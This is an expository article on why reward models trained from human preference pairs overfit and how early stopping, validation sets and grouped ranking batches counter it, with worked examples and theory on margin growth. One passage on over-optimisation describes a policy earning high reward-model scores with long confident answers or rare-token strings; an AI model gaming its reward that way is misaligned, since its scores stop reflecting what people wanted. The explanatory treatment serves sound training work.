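# Early stopping and held-out monitoring against overfitting in preference models

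## Preference models and what it means for one to overfit

A preference model, or reward model, is a language model that reads a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, the score. Developers train it on human comparisons so that the answers people prefer score higher. They then use the scores in place of human judgments, either to train a second language model, usually called the policy, or to pick the best of several answers the policy has written. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

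A preference model overfits when it keeps improving on the comparisons in its training data but stops improving, or gets worse, on new ones. The standard defence is to keep some comparisons out of training, test the model on them as it learns, and stop training when it no longer improves on them. People use "overfitting" loosely for at least three different faults, and how well this defence works depends on which fault has occurred.

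### How comparisons become scores

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe how OpenAI built the preference model behind InstructGPT, an early instruction-following version of GPT-3. About 40 contractors did the project's labelling. For each prompt, a labeller ranked between four and nine answers, which produced between six and 36 pairwise comparisons. Each comparison is a preference pair, which consists of two answers to one prompt and a label recording which one the labeller preferred. The training data covered 33,000 prompts.

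Raters are asked to compare answers rather than mark them out of ten because, as Zhao (2026) points out in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a rater may have no idea whether an answer deserves 7.3 or 8.1 but still be confident about which of two answers is more accurate or safer.

The preference model began as a 6-billion-parameter language model. The OpenAI team removed the final layer, which turns the model's internal state into probabilities for the next word, and had the model output one number instead. In most current implementations, a small linear layer computes this number from the internal state at the last token (a word or piece of a word) of the answer.

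Training then needs a rule that links scores to choices. The usual one is a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking things from pairwise contests; *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026) describes it as the default for this kind of model. Each contestant has a hidden positive strength, and the chance that A beats B is A's share of their combined strength. Strengths of 3 and 1 give A a 75% chance. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, shows the short step from there to scores. Write each strength as *e* raised to the power of a score, which lets scores take any value, positive or negative. Then divide the top and bottom of the fraction by the preferred answer's term. What remains depends only on the margin, the score of the preferred answer minus the score of the rejected one:

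P(preferred beats rejected) = σ(margin), where σ(m) = 1 / (1 + e^(−m))

The sigmoid function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. A margin of 0 gives a probability of 50%, a margin of 2 gives 88%, and a margin of −2 gives 12%.

Developers train a preference model by searching for the parameters that make the recorded preferences most probable. The probability of the whole dataset is the product of the probabilities the model gives to the recorded preference in each pair. Taking the negative natural logarithm turns this product into a sum with one term per pair. Each term is that pair's log loss, and developers minimise the average.

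Zhao describes the result, almost literally, as logistic regression on reward differences. Logistic regression predicts a yes-or-no outcome by adding up weighted inputs and passing the total through σ. Here the final linear layer supplies the weights, and the inputs are the differences between the model's internal representations of the two answers. Unlike ordinary logistic regression, training also adjusts the billions of parameters beneath that layer, which give the model its capacity to memorise.

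The zero point of the scale is arbitrary because only differences between scores matter. Adding 5 to the score of every answer to a prompt doesn't change any of the predicted probabilities, so a score of 3 means nothing by itself. Ouyang and colleagues set the zero point by shifting the scores so that answers written by their labellers averaged 0.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists several limitations of the formula: it doesn't allow ties, it assumes that anyone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C, and it reduces every kind of quality to one number. The labels are also matters of judgment. A labeller may reward confidence in a wrong answer, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes, and two reasonable labellers may disagree.

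### Four invented pairs

Suppose a preference model has scored both answers in four pairs.

| Pair | Preferred answer | Rejected answer | Margin | Probability of the recorded preference | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.1 | 0.1 | 2.0 | 0.88 | 0.127 |
| B | −0.3 | −1.3 | 1.0 | 0.73 | 0.313 |
| C | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.474 |
| D | 0.2 | 1.7 | −1.5 | 0.18 | 1.701 |

Accuracy, the share of pairs on which the preferred answer scores higher, is three out of four, or 75%. The mean margin is 0.5. The mean log loss is 0.654, only a little better than the 0.693 that a model would get by giving every pair a probability of one half. Pair D accounts for nearly two thirds of the total loss because log loss rises steeply for confident mistakes.

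Doubling every score leaves the order of the answers unchanged, so accuracy stays at 75%. The mean margin doubles to 1.0, which looks like an improvement, but the mean log loss rises to 0.877 because the model is now more confident about pair D and still wrong. That loss is worse than the model would get by assigning 50% to every pair. The doubling has worsened the model's calibration, which is the agreement between the probabilities it assigns and how often it is right. A calibrated model that assigns 88% to each of a hundred preferences is right on about 88 of them. In real training, too, the margin on the training pairs can keep growing after the model has stopped getting better at judging new pairs.

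### Held-out data and early stopping

An epoch is one full pass over the training data. Developers save copies of the model during training, and each copy is called a checkpoint.

Before training starts, developers also divide the preference pairs into three sets. The model learns from the training set. Developers use the validation set to make decisions during the run, such as when to stop, and use the test set once, after all the decisions, to report how good the model is. The test set has to be separate because picking the checkpoint with the best validation result makes that result slightly too optimistic. Held-out accuracy is accuracy on pairs kept out of training. Developers also need to take care in how they split the data. Ouyang and colleagues split their prompts by user, so that no one with prompts in the training set also had prompts in the validation or test sets.

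Early stopping means ending training, or going back to an earlier checkpoint, before the training loss has converged. Because validation results fluctuate, most rules allow a set number of consecutive evaluations without a new best result before stopping. This number is called the patience.

Early stopping is older than language models. *Geometry of Early Stopping in Linear Networks*, a paper by Dodier from the mid-1990s, lists two 1990 publications among the earliest references. One is Morgan and Bourlard's *Generalization and Parameter Estimation in Feedforward Nets*, whose main experiment still shows overfitting clearly. They trained small networks to sort 64 noisy points into 16 classes and tested them at intervals on a second copy of the same points with fresh noise. After 5,000 passes, their largest network correctly classified 47.2% of the training points and 40.5% of the test points.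 After 10,000 passes, it correctly classified 91.1% of the training points but only 28.1% of the test points.

In their speech-recognition work, Morgan and Bourlard checked a held-out set after every pass and stopped when it showed no further improvement. They also tried a three-way split, with one part of the data wholly independent of the training procedure, and found no significant difference between the results on the two held-out parts. (They called the part that guided training the "test" set and the untouched part the "validation" set, the reverse of current usage.)

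Wang, Venkatesh and Judd (1993), in *Optimal Stopping and Effective Machine Complexity in Learning*, showed for a simple class of networks that stopping some time before the training error reaches its minimum gives better results on new data. Dodier's analysis of linear models suggests why. Gradient descent follows the steepest slope, and the training error falls most steeply along the directions in which the inputs vary most, so it fits those broad patterns first. Stopping early leaves mostly unfitted the directions in which the inputs vary little, where the noise in a finite sample does the most damage.

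In 2012 Müller, in *Regularization Techniques to Improve Generalization*, called early stopping the first and most commonly used trick for helping neural networks generalise. But Amari, Murata and colleagues found in *Statistical Theory of Overtraining* that with very large samples the gain is small, even when training stops at the best moment. Preference models probably don't have nearly that much data for their size. InstructGPT's had 6 billion parameters and 33,000 training prompts.

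### Three failures that look alike

A preference model can overfit by memorising the labels of particular training pairs, including accidental labels. Ouyang and colleagues report that their training labellers agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. If labellers decide independently, that rate implies that at least about 16% of the labels go against what most of the labelling pool would have chosen. A model that matches every training label has learned these minority choices too.

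Preference models can memorise their training data quickly. When the InstructGPT team shuffled all their comparisons into one dataset, the model overfit in a single pass. Each answer appeared in several comparisons from the same ranking (up to eight, when a labeller ranked nine answers), so one pass over the comparisons meant several passes over each answer. The team then processed all the comparisons for each prompt as one unit, which stopped the overfitting and considerably improved validation accuracy and log loss.

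Held-out pairs from the same source reveal this failure, because memorised labels don't help the model on pairs it has never seen. Early stopping was designed to prevent it. In *Lecture 9*, Lambert cites John Schulman, a co-author of the InstructGPT paper, who calls the preference model's overfitting to its training set estimation error. Schulman distinguishes this from approximation error, where the model cannot fit people's preferences perfectly. Stopping sooner does not reduce approximation error, and stopping too soon makes the fit worse.

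A preference model can learn habits specific to the source of its data. In Zhao's example, labellers often prefer detailed answers because the short ones leave out important qualifications, and the model may learn that length itself is good. This pattern holds equally well in validation pairs from the same labellers and answer-writing models, so learning it raises held-out accuracy. The problem will show up only on pairs from a different source, such as other labellers, prompts or answer-writing models, or on pairs built so that the longer answer is the worse one.

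Ouyang and colleagues measured one version of this. They divided their labellers into five groups, trained on four groups at a time and tested on the fifth. Accuracy was 72.4% for labellers whose data the model had trained on and 69.6% for the others. The loss is modest, but the experiment changed only the labellers, so it did not test accuracy on answers from a very different model.

Early stopping is at best a partial remedy when a preference model learns to rely on response length. If the stopping rule uses held-out pairs from the same source as the training data, training will continue while the habit gets stronger. Using pairs from another source can identify a checkpoint from before the habit formed, provided the model learned it late. Length is so easy to learn that there may be no such checkpoint, in which case the training data has to change.

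**Over-optimisation** can occur only when developers train a policy towards high scores from the preference model. Past some point, the policy's real quality falls while its scores keep rising. Lambert distinguishes this from overfitting, in which accuracy on the training data diverges from accuracy on held-out data for the same task. In over-optimisation, he says, the policy does get better at earning the score, but the score no longer reflects what people wanted. His examples are long, confident answers that are no more helpful, and strings of rare tokens that happen to score well.

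Zhao describes the same failure as a shift in the data. The preference model learned from one set of models' answers, and the optimised policy writes answers unlike any of those, so the preference model has to extrapolate. The two accounts disagree about whether this is a problem of generalisation, and each seems right about some cases. If labellers overrate confident prose, the measure was wrong from the start, and more labels from the same people would not help. But a preference model that gives a high score to a string of rare tokens that any labeller would reject has generalised badly, and labels on such strings would help.

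On either account, a fixed set of held-out pairs gives little warning of over-optimisation, because its answers were not optimised for the preference model's score. Early stopping of the preference model cannot detect over-optimisation either, since that model's training usually finishes before the policy's begins. It can leave the policy with fewer memorised errors to exploit, though how much this helps is a separate question. The direct controls are in the policy's training, where developers can end the run sooner or penalise the policy for drifting too far from its starting point.

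## Why the training margin is a poor signal for stopping

The average margin on the training pairs is easy to plot while a preference model trains, but it isn't a reliable guide to whether the model is improving or when to stop. If the model is large enough to order every training pair correctly, training can always lower the log loss by making the margins bigger, even if the model is no longer learning anything about new pairs.

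### A loss with no lowest point

In the simplest preference model, training updates only the final linear layer. The margin is then *w* · *x*, where *w* is that layer's weights and *x* is the difference between the internal representations of the two answers. The training data are linearly separable if some *w* gives every pair a positive margin.

A big enough model can easily separate the training pairs, meaning that it gives every pair a positive margin. If there are at least as many weights as pairs, and no difference vector is a linear combination of the others, one can solve for weights that give every pair a margin of exactly 1. *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression* (Wu, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) uses this argument to show that such data are always separable. The argument doesn't depend on the labels, so a model of this size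 could separate the pairs even if the labels came from coin flips.

If *w* separates the data, every margin is positive, so doubling *w* doubles every margin and lowers the log loss on every pair. Each further doubling lowers the loss again. The loss approaches zero but never reaches it, because log(1 + e^(−m)) is positive for any finite margin *m*. Therefore, no finite *w* minimizes the log loss on separable data.

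Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) prove in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* that, when the data are separable, the slope of the loss is not zero at any finite setting of the weights. A small move in a separating direction always raises the margin on every pair and so lowers every term of the loss. Gradient descent with a small enough step size therefore never converges to a finite setting of the weights. The weights grow without limit, and so does the margin on every training pair.

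The margin keeps growing because of the shape of the log loss, and this would not happen with every loss. The hinge loss is exactly zero once the margin passes a fixed value, and *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Nacson, Lee and colleagues, 2019) notes that gradient descent with this loss typically settles at a finite point. Contradictory labels also stop the growth. If 100 people compare the same two answers and 73 prefer the first, the log loss on those labels is lowest at a margin of about 1, so training does not push the margin beyond that. When each pair has only one label, nothing in the training data contradicts that label, and the margin can keep growing.

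### The margin as a clock

The main theorem of Soudry and colleagues gives the speed of this growth. After *t* steps of gradient descent, the weights are

w(t) = ŵ log t + ρ(t)

Here ŵ is the shortest weight vector that gives every training pair a margin of at least 1. Its direction is called the maximum-margin direction because it maximizes the smallest margin relative to the length of the weights. The remainder ρ(t) stays bounded for almost every dataset, and otherwise grows no faster than log log *t*.

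The theorem assumes that the data are separable and that the score is a linear function of fixed features, without a constant term, which would cancel out of a margin anyway. The loss must be smooth and decreasing with an exponential tail, as the log loss is. Each step must use the whole dataset and a fixed, sufficiently small step size. The theorem holds for any starting point.

The logarithm comes from the tail of the loss. When a pair's margin *m* is large, its gradient shrinks like e^(−m), so the margin grows at a rate proportional to e^(−m) and therefore grows like log *t*. The tail also determines the direction in which the weights grow. A pair with a margin of 10 has a gradient about 150 times smaller than a pair with a margin of 5, so the pairs with the smallest margins soon contribute nearly all of the total gradient. With noisy labels, those pairs are likely to include the ones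 whose labels contradict the rest of the data.

Under ŵ, the hardest pairs have a margin of 1. Late in training, their margin is therefore log *t* plus a bounded term, so it rises by about 2.3 with each tenfold increase in training time. This holds for nearly any separable dataset, whether its labels are good or bad, so the margin mostly reflects how long the model has trained.

The training loss is a poor signal for a different reason. It falls like 1/*t*, while the direction of the weights approaches its limit only at a rate of 1/log *t*, so the loss can be tiny and its curve flat long before the model's ranking of new answers has settled. Soudry and colleagues therefore warn against stopping when the training loss plateaus, and point out that the error rate on new data may still be falling then, even if validation loss is rising.

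### What carries over to large networks and to Adam

A similar pattern appears in deep networks. Soudry and colleagues trained an image classifier for 4,000 epochs. Between epoch 50 and the end, the training loss fell from 0.1 to 0.00003, while the norm of the last layer's weights only roughly doubled, from 13.6 to 27.5.

The proof covers much less, applying only to the last layer of a network if the layers beneath it have stopped changing, and to a single trained layer if the network's units have stopped switching on and off. Nacson and colleagues extend the result to deep linear networks, which have several layers with nothing nonlinear between them, but they have to assume that the loss goes to zero and that the weights and gradients settle into fixed directions.

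Other extensions to deep networks usually require homogeneity, which means that multiplying all the parameters by a constant multiplies the output by a fixed power of that constant. Modern language models lack this property because they use residual connections, which add a layer's input back to its output. *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Non-Homogeneous Deep Networks* (2025) extends the theory to nearly homogeneous networks, under the exponential loss and with further conditions. None of these results is a theorem about a preference model with billions of parameters.

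The optimiser also affects how fast the margins grow. Developers usually train language models with Adam or a close relative, which divides each parameter's step by a running estimate of the size of its recent gradients. Plain gradient descent slows down as the gradients shrink, but Adam largely cancels that slowdown. *The Implicit Bias of Adam on Separable Data* (Zhang, Zou and Cao, 2024) analyses Adam on linear models and finds that the training loss can fall exponentially in the sum of the step sizes. If the step size shrinks like 1/√*t*, that sum grows like √*t*, and so do the margins. They are then even further from levelling off than under the log *t* law.

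Zhang and colleagues also find that their version of Adam approaches a different limiting direction, which maximises the smallest margin relative to the largest single weight rather than to the overall (Euclidean) length of the weights. Their version leaves out Adam's stability constant, a small number that prevents division by zero. With the constant included, the direction eventually reverts to the one gradient descent would find, but this can take a very long time. *On the Two Faces of Adam in Separable Linear Classification* (Fan and Szepesvári, 2026) shows that Adam's steps start to resemble ordinary gradient steps only when the gradients are small compared with the constant, and that the direction catches up much later still. The default constant in PyTorch, a common software library, is 10^(−8). A pair's gradient falls to that size at a margin of roughly 18, where the model gives odds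 of 100 million to one. Few developers would want to train a preference model for that long, and the late change of direction can improve or worsen its performance on new data.

Both analyses assume that every step uses the full dataset. *Implicit Bias of Per-sample Adam on Separable Data* (2025) studies Adam with one example per step and finds that the limiting direction then depends on the batching scheme and the data. On some datasets, it is the Euclidean maximum-margin direction.

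Nobody can say which direction a large preference model is heading in. But the loss still has no minimum as long as the model can order every training pair correctly and scale up its scores, because larger margins then lower the loss. When a margin curve flattens, the more likely causes are a learning rate that has decayed towards zero or an explicit penalty on large weights. The flattening is not evidence that the model has learned all it can from the data.

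### One pair with one label

A minimal example shows how this growth affects predictions. In it, 73% of people would prefer the first of two answers, so the true preference probability is 0.73 and the true margin is 1. One labeller picks the first answer, which is the majority view, so the label is correct. The model's only adjustable number is its margin *m*, which starts at 0.

Gradient flow is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. Under it, the margin grows at a rate equal to the slope of the log loss:

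dm/dt = 1 / (1 + e^m)

Multiplying both sides by 1 + e^m and integrating from *m* = 0 gives

m + e^m = 1 + t

The equation has no simple closed form for *m*, but it is easy to solve numerically. Since 73% of fresh labels for the same pair will favour the first answer, we can also compute the expected log loss on those labels for each margin.

| Training time t | Margin | Probability given to the recorded preference | Training loss | Expected loss on fresh labels |
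|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.693 | 0.69 |
| 2.7 | 1.0 | 0.73 | 0.313 | 0.58 |
| 10 | 2.2 | 0.90 | 0.107 | 0.69 |
| 100 | 4.6 | 0.99 | 0.010 | 1.24 |
| 1,000 | 6.9 | 0.999 | 0.001 | 1.86 |

The expected loss on fresh labels is lowest at *t* = 2.7, when the margin equals its true value. By *t* = 10 the model is no better than one that gives every answer a 50% chance, and by *t* = 1,000 it is far worse. The training loss falls throughout. The margin is positive at every time after zero, so the ranking never changes and accuracy on fresh labels stays at 73%.

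The equation for *m* doesn't include the true probability, 0.73, so a pair on which 99% of people agreed would produce the same training curve, although its margin ought to rise to 4.6. The curve would also be the same if the pair's single label were wrong. In 27% of cases the labeller would have picked the second answer, and the model would then have grown confident in the opposite ranking at the same speed. In that case the best time to stop is *t* = 0, before any training. Someone who had to choose one stopping time without knowing whether the label was right would do best, on average, at about *t* = 1, with a margin of 0.43.

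No rule based on the training margin or the training loss can distinguish these cases, because the curves are identical. That requires knowing how often other people would disagree with the label, which only more labels can show. In a real dataset, those labels can be on other pairs, because a model that has learned something general from one pair will apply it to others, and the labels there show whether its confidence was justified.

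### A thousand comparisons against one

Real preference data mix common comparisons with rare ones. *Iterative Data Smoothing* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2024) studies this mixture in a multi-armed bandit, a standard toy problem in which one chooses among several options, called arms, with hidden rewards. Here three arms represent answers, with true rewards of 1, 0 and 0, and the preference model stores a score for each.

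Suppose the dataset compares arm 1 with arm 2 a thousand times and arm 1 with arm 3 only once, and arm 1 wins each comparison with probability 0.73. Arm 1's share of wins against arm 2 will be close to 0.73, so the fitted margin between them will be close to 1. As in the one-pair example, full training sends the margin between arms 1 and 3 to plus infinity if arm 1 wins their single comparison, and to minus infinity if arm 3 wins, which happens with probability 0.27. If arm 3 wins, a policy that picks the highest-scoring arm will pick arm 3 and earn a reward of 0 instead of 1 because of one label out of 1,001.

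Zhu and colleagues prove this as a theorem. For any number of comparisons *n* above 500, there is a three-armed problem in which, with probability at least 0.09, the fully trained model's expected log loss on new comparisons exceeds that of the true rewards by more than any fixed amount. In this problem, each comparison involves arm 3 with probability 1/*n*. About 37% of such datasets contain exactly one comparison with arm 3, and arm 3 wins in 27% of those, which gives a probability of roughly 0.10. The loss diverges even when the single label is correct, as it did for the single pair, so 0.09 understates how often the loss diverges and is closer to the chance that the model also chooses the wrong arm. With more rare arms, the probability of an arbitrarily large loss approaches 1.

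The theorem describes a worst case in which the comparison frequencies must depend on the dataset size *n*. If they stay fixed as the dataset grows, every pair eventually gets enough labels and the fitted scores converge to the true ones. A table of scores also shares nothing between arms, whereas training on thousands of similar answers can help a language model score a rare one sensibly. But the similar answers constrain that score only as long as the model cannot fit the rare label separately, and a model with billions of parameters often can.

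Stopping early helps because well-covered comparisons move the scores much faster. Zhu and colleagues work out what happens after a single gradient step, starting from equal scores:

score(a) − score(b) = α × [(wins − losses of a) − (wins − losses of b)]

where α is the step size. Take the unlucky dataset, in which arm 3 won its only comparison, and suppose arm 1 beat arm 2 in 731 of their thousand. Arm 1 has 731 wins and 270 losses, a balance of 461. Arm 3 has a balance of 1. After one step arm 1 is far ahead, and the policy chooses correctly. One comparison can shift a balance by only one, however badly it misleads.

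This advantage lasts for a while as training continues. If the two margins could move independently, gradient flow on the summed loss would bring the well-covered margin to within 2% of its true value by *t* = 0.02, when the margin on the lone comparison would have reached only 0.01.

The one-step model penalises rarely seen arms, as Zhu and colleagues say, but only if those arms are good. It favours rarely seen arms that are bad. Arm 2 has a balance of −462 and arm 3 a balance of 1 or −1, so after one step the model scores arm 3 far above arm 2, although the two are equally good. More accurately, early stopping discounts the evidence about rarely seen answers and leaves their scores near the starting point. Whether that is safe depends on the other answers, because a rarely seen answer loses to a frequently compared one with a strong record but wins if all the frequently compared answers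 have poor records.

### When the ranking suffers too

In the single-pair example, overtraining ruined the calibration but not the ranking. A developer who just wants to pick the best of several answers needs only the ranking, so overtraining may be harmless for that purpose.

A theorem supports this view for clean labels. Shamir (2020), in *Gradient Methods Never Overfit On Separable Data*, assumes that the whole population of examples is separable with some minimum margin, so one set of weights would order every new example correctly too. He shows that the error rate on new examples falls at a near-optimal rate until the number of training steps roughly equals the number of training examples, then stays near-optimal however long training continues.

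Preference labels don't meet that assumption. InstructGPT's labellers often disagreed, and no set of weights can match people who contradict each other. With this kind of noise, a large model may be able to separate the training data even though the population is not separable. Wu and colleagues study this situation using Gaussian features, labels that follow a logistic formula with a constant amount of noise, and a model with at least as many effective parameters as training examples.

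They compare gradient descent stopped at a well-chosen time with the same algorithm run to convergence. The stopped version is calibrated, meaning that its predicted probabilities approach the true ones as the dataset grows, and its expected log loss approaches the lowest achievable value. Both results hold for every problem that fits their assumptions. The converged version's expected log loss grows to infinity, as in the last column of the table above, and the average squared gap between its predicted probabilities and the true ones stays above a fixed positive level.

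Their result on the error rate shows that, for some problems, rescaling the scores after training would not help, because the result covers every estimator that orders all the training examples correctly (an interpolating estimator). When the useful signal lies in a few directions and the number of dimensions is somewhat larger than the number of examples *n*, every such estimator has an error rate above the minimum by at least an amount proportional to 1/√(log *n*). Halving that amount requires quadrupling log *n*, for example by going from a thousand examples to a trillion. Early-stopped gradient descent needs a number of examples that grows only polynomially as the target error shrinks.

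Buna, Liu and Rebeschini (2026), in *Minimax Optimal Early-Stopped Gradient Descent for Gaussian Mixture Classification*, reach a similar conclusion in a different setting, where the examples form two overlapping clusters and a random share of the labels is flipped. In their simulation with 972 examples, 3,888 dimensions and 10% of labels flipped, the error rate on new data falls, then rises as the model approaches a perfect fit. They also prove that when the variance of the features is concentrated in relatively few directions, no method can improve on early-stopped gradient descent by more than a constant factor in the worst case.

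These results are in tension with the advice of Soudry and colleagues to keep training after the training error reaches zero. The difference is mostly due to label noise. Widening the margins of the hardest training pairs refines the ranking if those pairs are subtle but correctly labelled, and can damage it if they are mislabelled. It doesn't always do so, since research on "benign overfitting" has found high-dimensional problems in which a model fits noisy labels perfectly and still predicts well. All of these theorems concern linear models, and none of them establishes which case a given preference dataset falls into. Still, a developer whose labels are as noisy as InstructGPT's has good reason to worry that widening the margins will make the ranking worse.

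### The link to penalising large weights

L2 regularisation, which is closely related to early stopping, adds a penalty of (λ/2)‖w‖² to the training loss, where ‖w‖ is the length of the weight vector. With the penalty, the loss has a minimum at finite weights even on separable data, because beyond some point larger weights increase the penalty more than they reduce the training loss. Stopping early has a similar effect because gradient descent that starts from zero needs time to build up large weights.

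Wu and colleagues compare the stopped weights with the penalised weights by setting λ to 1 divided by the training time (the number of steps multiplied by the step size). For any smooth convex loss and any stopping time, the two sets of weights then point in directions at most 45 degrees apart, and their lengths differ by a factor of between 0.585 and 3.415. The match is tighter for least-squares regression. *Basic Inequalities for First-Order Optimization with Applications to Statistical Risk Analysis* (2025) cites a 2019 result by Ali and colleagues that the expected error of the stopped solution is at most 1.69 times that of the penalised one.

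In the one-pair example, the penalised margins at λ = 1/10, 1/100 and 1/1,000 are about 1.6, 3.4 and 5.2, while the stopped margins at the corresponding times are 2.2, 4.6 and 6.9. Training for longer has a similar effect to weakening the penalty.

The resemblance between early stopping and a weight penalty has limits. As training continues, the distance between the stopped and penalised weights shrinks to zero on many separable datasets, but Wu and colleagues construct a two-example dataset on which it grows for ever. In a preference model, a weight penalty makes the margin curve level off at a height that depends on λ. A developer still has to choose λ, and the training data are no better a guide to that choice than to when to stop.

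### The stopping time that needs the answer

In their sharper result, Wu and colleagues stop training as soon as the training loss drops to what the true weights would achieve on the same data. Past that point, the model fits the training labels better than the true weights do, and the extra fit must come from fitting noise.

On the single pair, this rule gives the best stopping time whether the label is correct or wrong. If the label is correct, the true margin of 1 has a log loss of 0.313, which training reaches at *t* = 2.7. If the label is wrong, the true margin has a log loss of 1.313, which is worse than the untrained model's 0.693, so under the rule the model isn't trained at all.

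The rule requires the true weights, which are unknown during training, and Wu and colleagues say that theirs is not a practical algorithm. Buna and colleagues stop when the length of the weight vector reaches four times that of the ideal weights, which are also unknown. They describe their stopping time as proof that a good stopping point exists, and note that rules computed from the data alone are best understood in regression, where training and testing use the same loss.

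Labeller agreement gives a rough estimate of the loss a model can reach without memorising labels. Suppose labellers judge independently and agree 72.6% of the time, as InstructGPT's did. A model that predicted every true probability would then have an average log loss between 0.38 and 0.45 on their labels. The loss would be 0.45 if disagreement were spread evenly over all pairs, and 0.38 if some pairs were coin flips and the rest unanimous. A training loss well below 0.38 would strongly suggest that the model had memorised labels. A training loss of 0.42 would be weak evidence either way, since a model can reach that loss by memorising some of the noise in the labels while missing some real patterns.

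A validation set fills the gap more directly, because memorising training labels does not improve performance on it. When fitting the training labels more closely no longer improves performance on the validation pairs, the model has reached the point that the theoretical rule would have identified, to within sampling noise.

### Rules that watch only the training loss

Some developers stop on training loss alone. Brown, Ek and Mullins (2025), in *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings*, train reward models for simulated control tasks such as landing a spacecraft. Their method, LEOPARD, learns from preference pairs and demonstrations, which are recordings of behaviour to imitate or avoid. They stop training when the loss changes by less than 10% of its previous value for three steps in a row. They also set a hard limit of 256 epochs on the smallest source of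 data, which training rarely reaches.

The number of training steps isn't fixed, because the amount of each kind of data changes from one round to the next and no single number would suit every round. The model can easily tell demonstrations from the learner's own behaviour, so a few epochs are enough, and more would risk overfitting. Preferences between similar stretches of behaviour take longer to learn.

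On the single pair, the rule's stopping point depends on how often the loss is read. If a developer reads it at intervals of 1 unit of training time, the third consecutive change below 10% comes at *t* = 12, when the margin is 2.4 and the expected loss on fresh labels is 0.73, worse than a coin flip. If the interval is 0.1, as with a step size ten times smaller, every change is below 4% from the start, and the rule stops training at *t* = 0.3, with a margin of 0.14. The same threshold leads to overtraining in the first case and undertraining in the second, so a developer who changes the learning rate also changes the stopping rule. With small batches, the stopping point also depends on random variation in the loss from one batch to the next.

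Brown and colleagues report that the rule struck a good balance in practice, and LEOPARD beat the methods they compared it with when it could learn from both preferences and demonstrations. Those results don't isolate the effect of the stopping rule. Their tests of one rival method come closer, because they ran it both with a dynamic number of epochs and with a fixed 1, 2, 4 or 8. On the lunar lander task, the dynamic version scored −684 and the fixed versions scored between −2,270 and −813, though its lead over the best of them was within the noise. On a task with a four-legged robot, the dynamic version came last with −1,130, while the fixed versions scored between −300 and 150.

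A rule of this kind is defensible in roughly the conditions that Brown and colleagues had. Feedback was scarce, so holding some out would have left much less for training. They retrained the reward model in each of eight rounds, with new comparisons of the learner's latest behaviour that could correct mistakes from the previous round. The tasks were simulated and had a known true reward, so they could measure whether the whole procedure worked. Nearly noiseless labels would also help justify the rule, given Shamir's theorem. None of these conditions holds for a developer who trains a large preference model once, on a fixed set of noisy human labels, and then optimises a policy against it for a long time. Such a developer can usually spare a few hundred or a few thousand pairs for validation.

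During the first pass over the data, the training loss is a fair estimate of the loss on new pairs, because the model has not yet seen the pairs in each batch. This holds only if the developer records the loss on each batch before updating the weights on it, and if no answer in the batch has appeared in an earlier comparison. From the second pass onwards, the model has already trained on every pair, so the training loss also reflects what it has memorised.

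## How many passes over the data a preference model tolerates

The simplest stopping rule is to train for one epoch, so that the model sees each preference pair once. This requires no held-out data, and developers have often trained preference models this way since InstructGPT. But on a particular dataset, stopping after one epoch can be too early or too late.

### The InstructGPT runs

Ouyang and colleagues trained InstructGPT's final preference model for one epoch in batches of 64 prompts, so the run took just over 500 updates. When they trained for several epochs, the model soon overfit and its validation loss clearly worsened. The learning rate, which sets the size of each update, mattered much less, and changing it by up to 50% gave similar results.

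For InstructGPT, OpenAI used validation loss to decide how long to train the preference model, but not the policy. Before the reinforcement learning, it fine-tuned GPT-3 on answers written by labellers. Validation loss got worse after one epoch here too, but OpenAI trained for 16 epochs because the extra training improved both the model's preference-model scores and its ratings from people. There was no such quick check for the preference model, since finding out how good a policy it produces means training one.

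### Nine answers make 36 pairs

Even one epoch was too many when the team separated and shuffled the comparisons from each ranking, because each answer appeared in several comparisons and the model therefore trained on it several times per epoch. A labeller who ranks *K* answers implicitly compares each of them with the *K* − 1 others, so each answer appears in *K* − 1 pairs. Multiplying *K* by *K* − 1 counts every pair twice, so a ranking yields *K*(*K* − 1)/2 pairs. With nine answers, that makes 36 pairs, with each answer in eight.

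Those 36 pairs contain much less information than 36 independent judgments, because many of the labels follow from others. If A beat B and B beat C, then A must also beat C. Nine answers can be ranked in 362,880 ways, so picking out one ranking takes about 18.5 bits, or yes-or-no choices.

After shuffling, the 36 pairs land in different batches, and the model updates its weights on the same answer up to eight times. If every ordering of the answers is equally likely beforehand, an answer that won its first comparison will win its second with probability 2/3, and one that won its first seven will win its eighth with probability 8/9. A model can therefore lower its training loss within the first epoch just by memorising answers and their earlier results, which doesn't help on a new prompt.

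The team's fix was to batch each ranking's pairs together and average their losses. This works because the model computes every score with the same weights, before any of the 36 results has changed them, so it cannot use one result to predict another. Many of the updates also cancel. If all nine answers start with equal scores, each pair pushes its winner up and its loser down by the same amount, and the total push on an answer is proportional to its wins minus its losses. That difference is 8 for the best answer, 6 for the next and 0 for the middle one. With shuffled pairs, the middle answer gets four pushes up and four down in separate updates, and each can leave a trace of that text in the weights.

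Grouping the pairs also takes less compute, because the model processes each answer once instead of eight times. But it changes the number of comparisons in a batch (up to 2,304 for InstructGPT) and so the number of updates in an epoch, which may account for part of the improvement.

*HelpSteer3* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar comparison from NVIDIA. Its 70-billion-parameter preference model judges how well an editor has revised an answer in response to written feedback. For each original answer, the dataset pairs a good edit once with a bad edit and once with no edit, so the good edit appears twice. Keeping the two pairs in the same batch gave slightly lower validation loss and slightly higher validation accuracy than putting them in separate batches. A small gain is about what one would expect, since the grouping removes one repeat rather than seven.

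### Why the first pass is different

There is a good theoretical reason to treat the first pass as special. Write *L*(*w*) for the expected log loss on new pairs when the model has weights *w*. If a pair had no influence on *w*, it is just another new pair, and so

average slope of the loss on one fresh pair = slope of *L* at *w*

During the first pass, every batch contains pairs the model has not yet trained on. Each update is noisy, but on average it follows the slope of the expected loss on new pairs, which a test set estimates, and there is no separate training loss to overfit. On the second pass, the weights already depend on every pair, so training follows the slope of the loss on this particular collection of labels instead.

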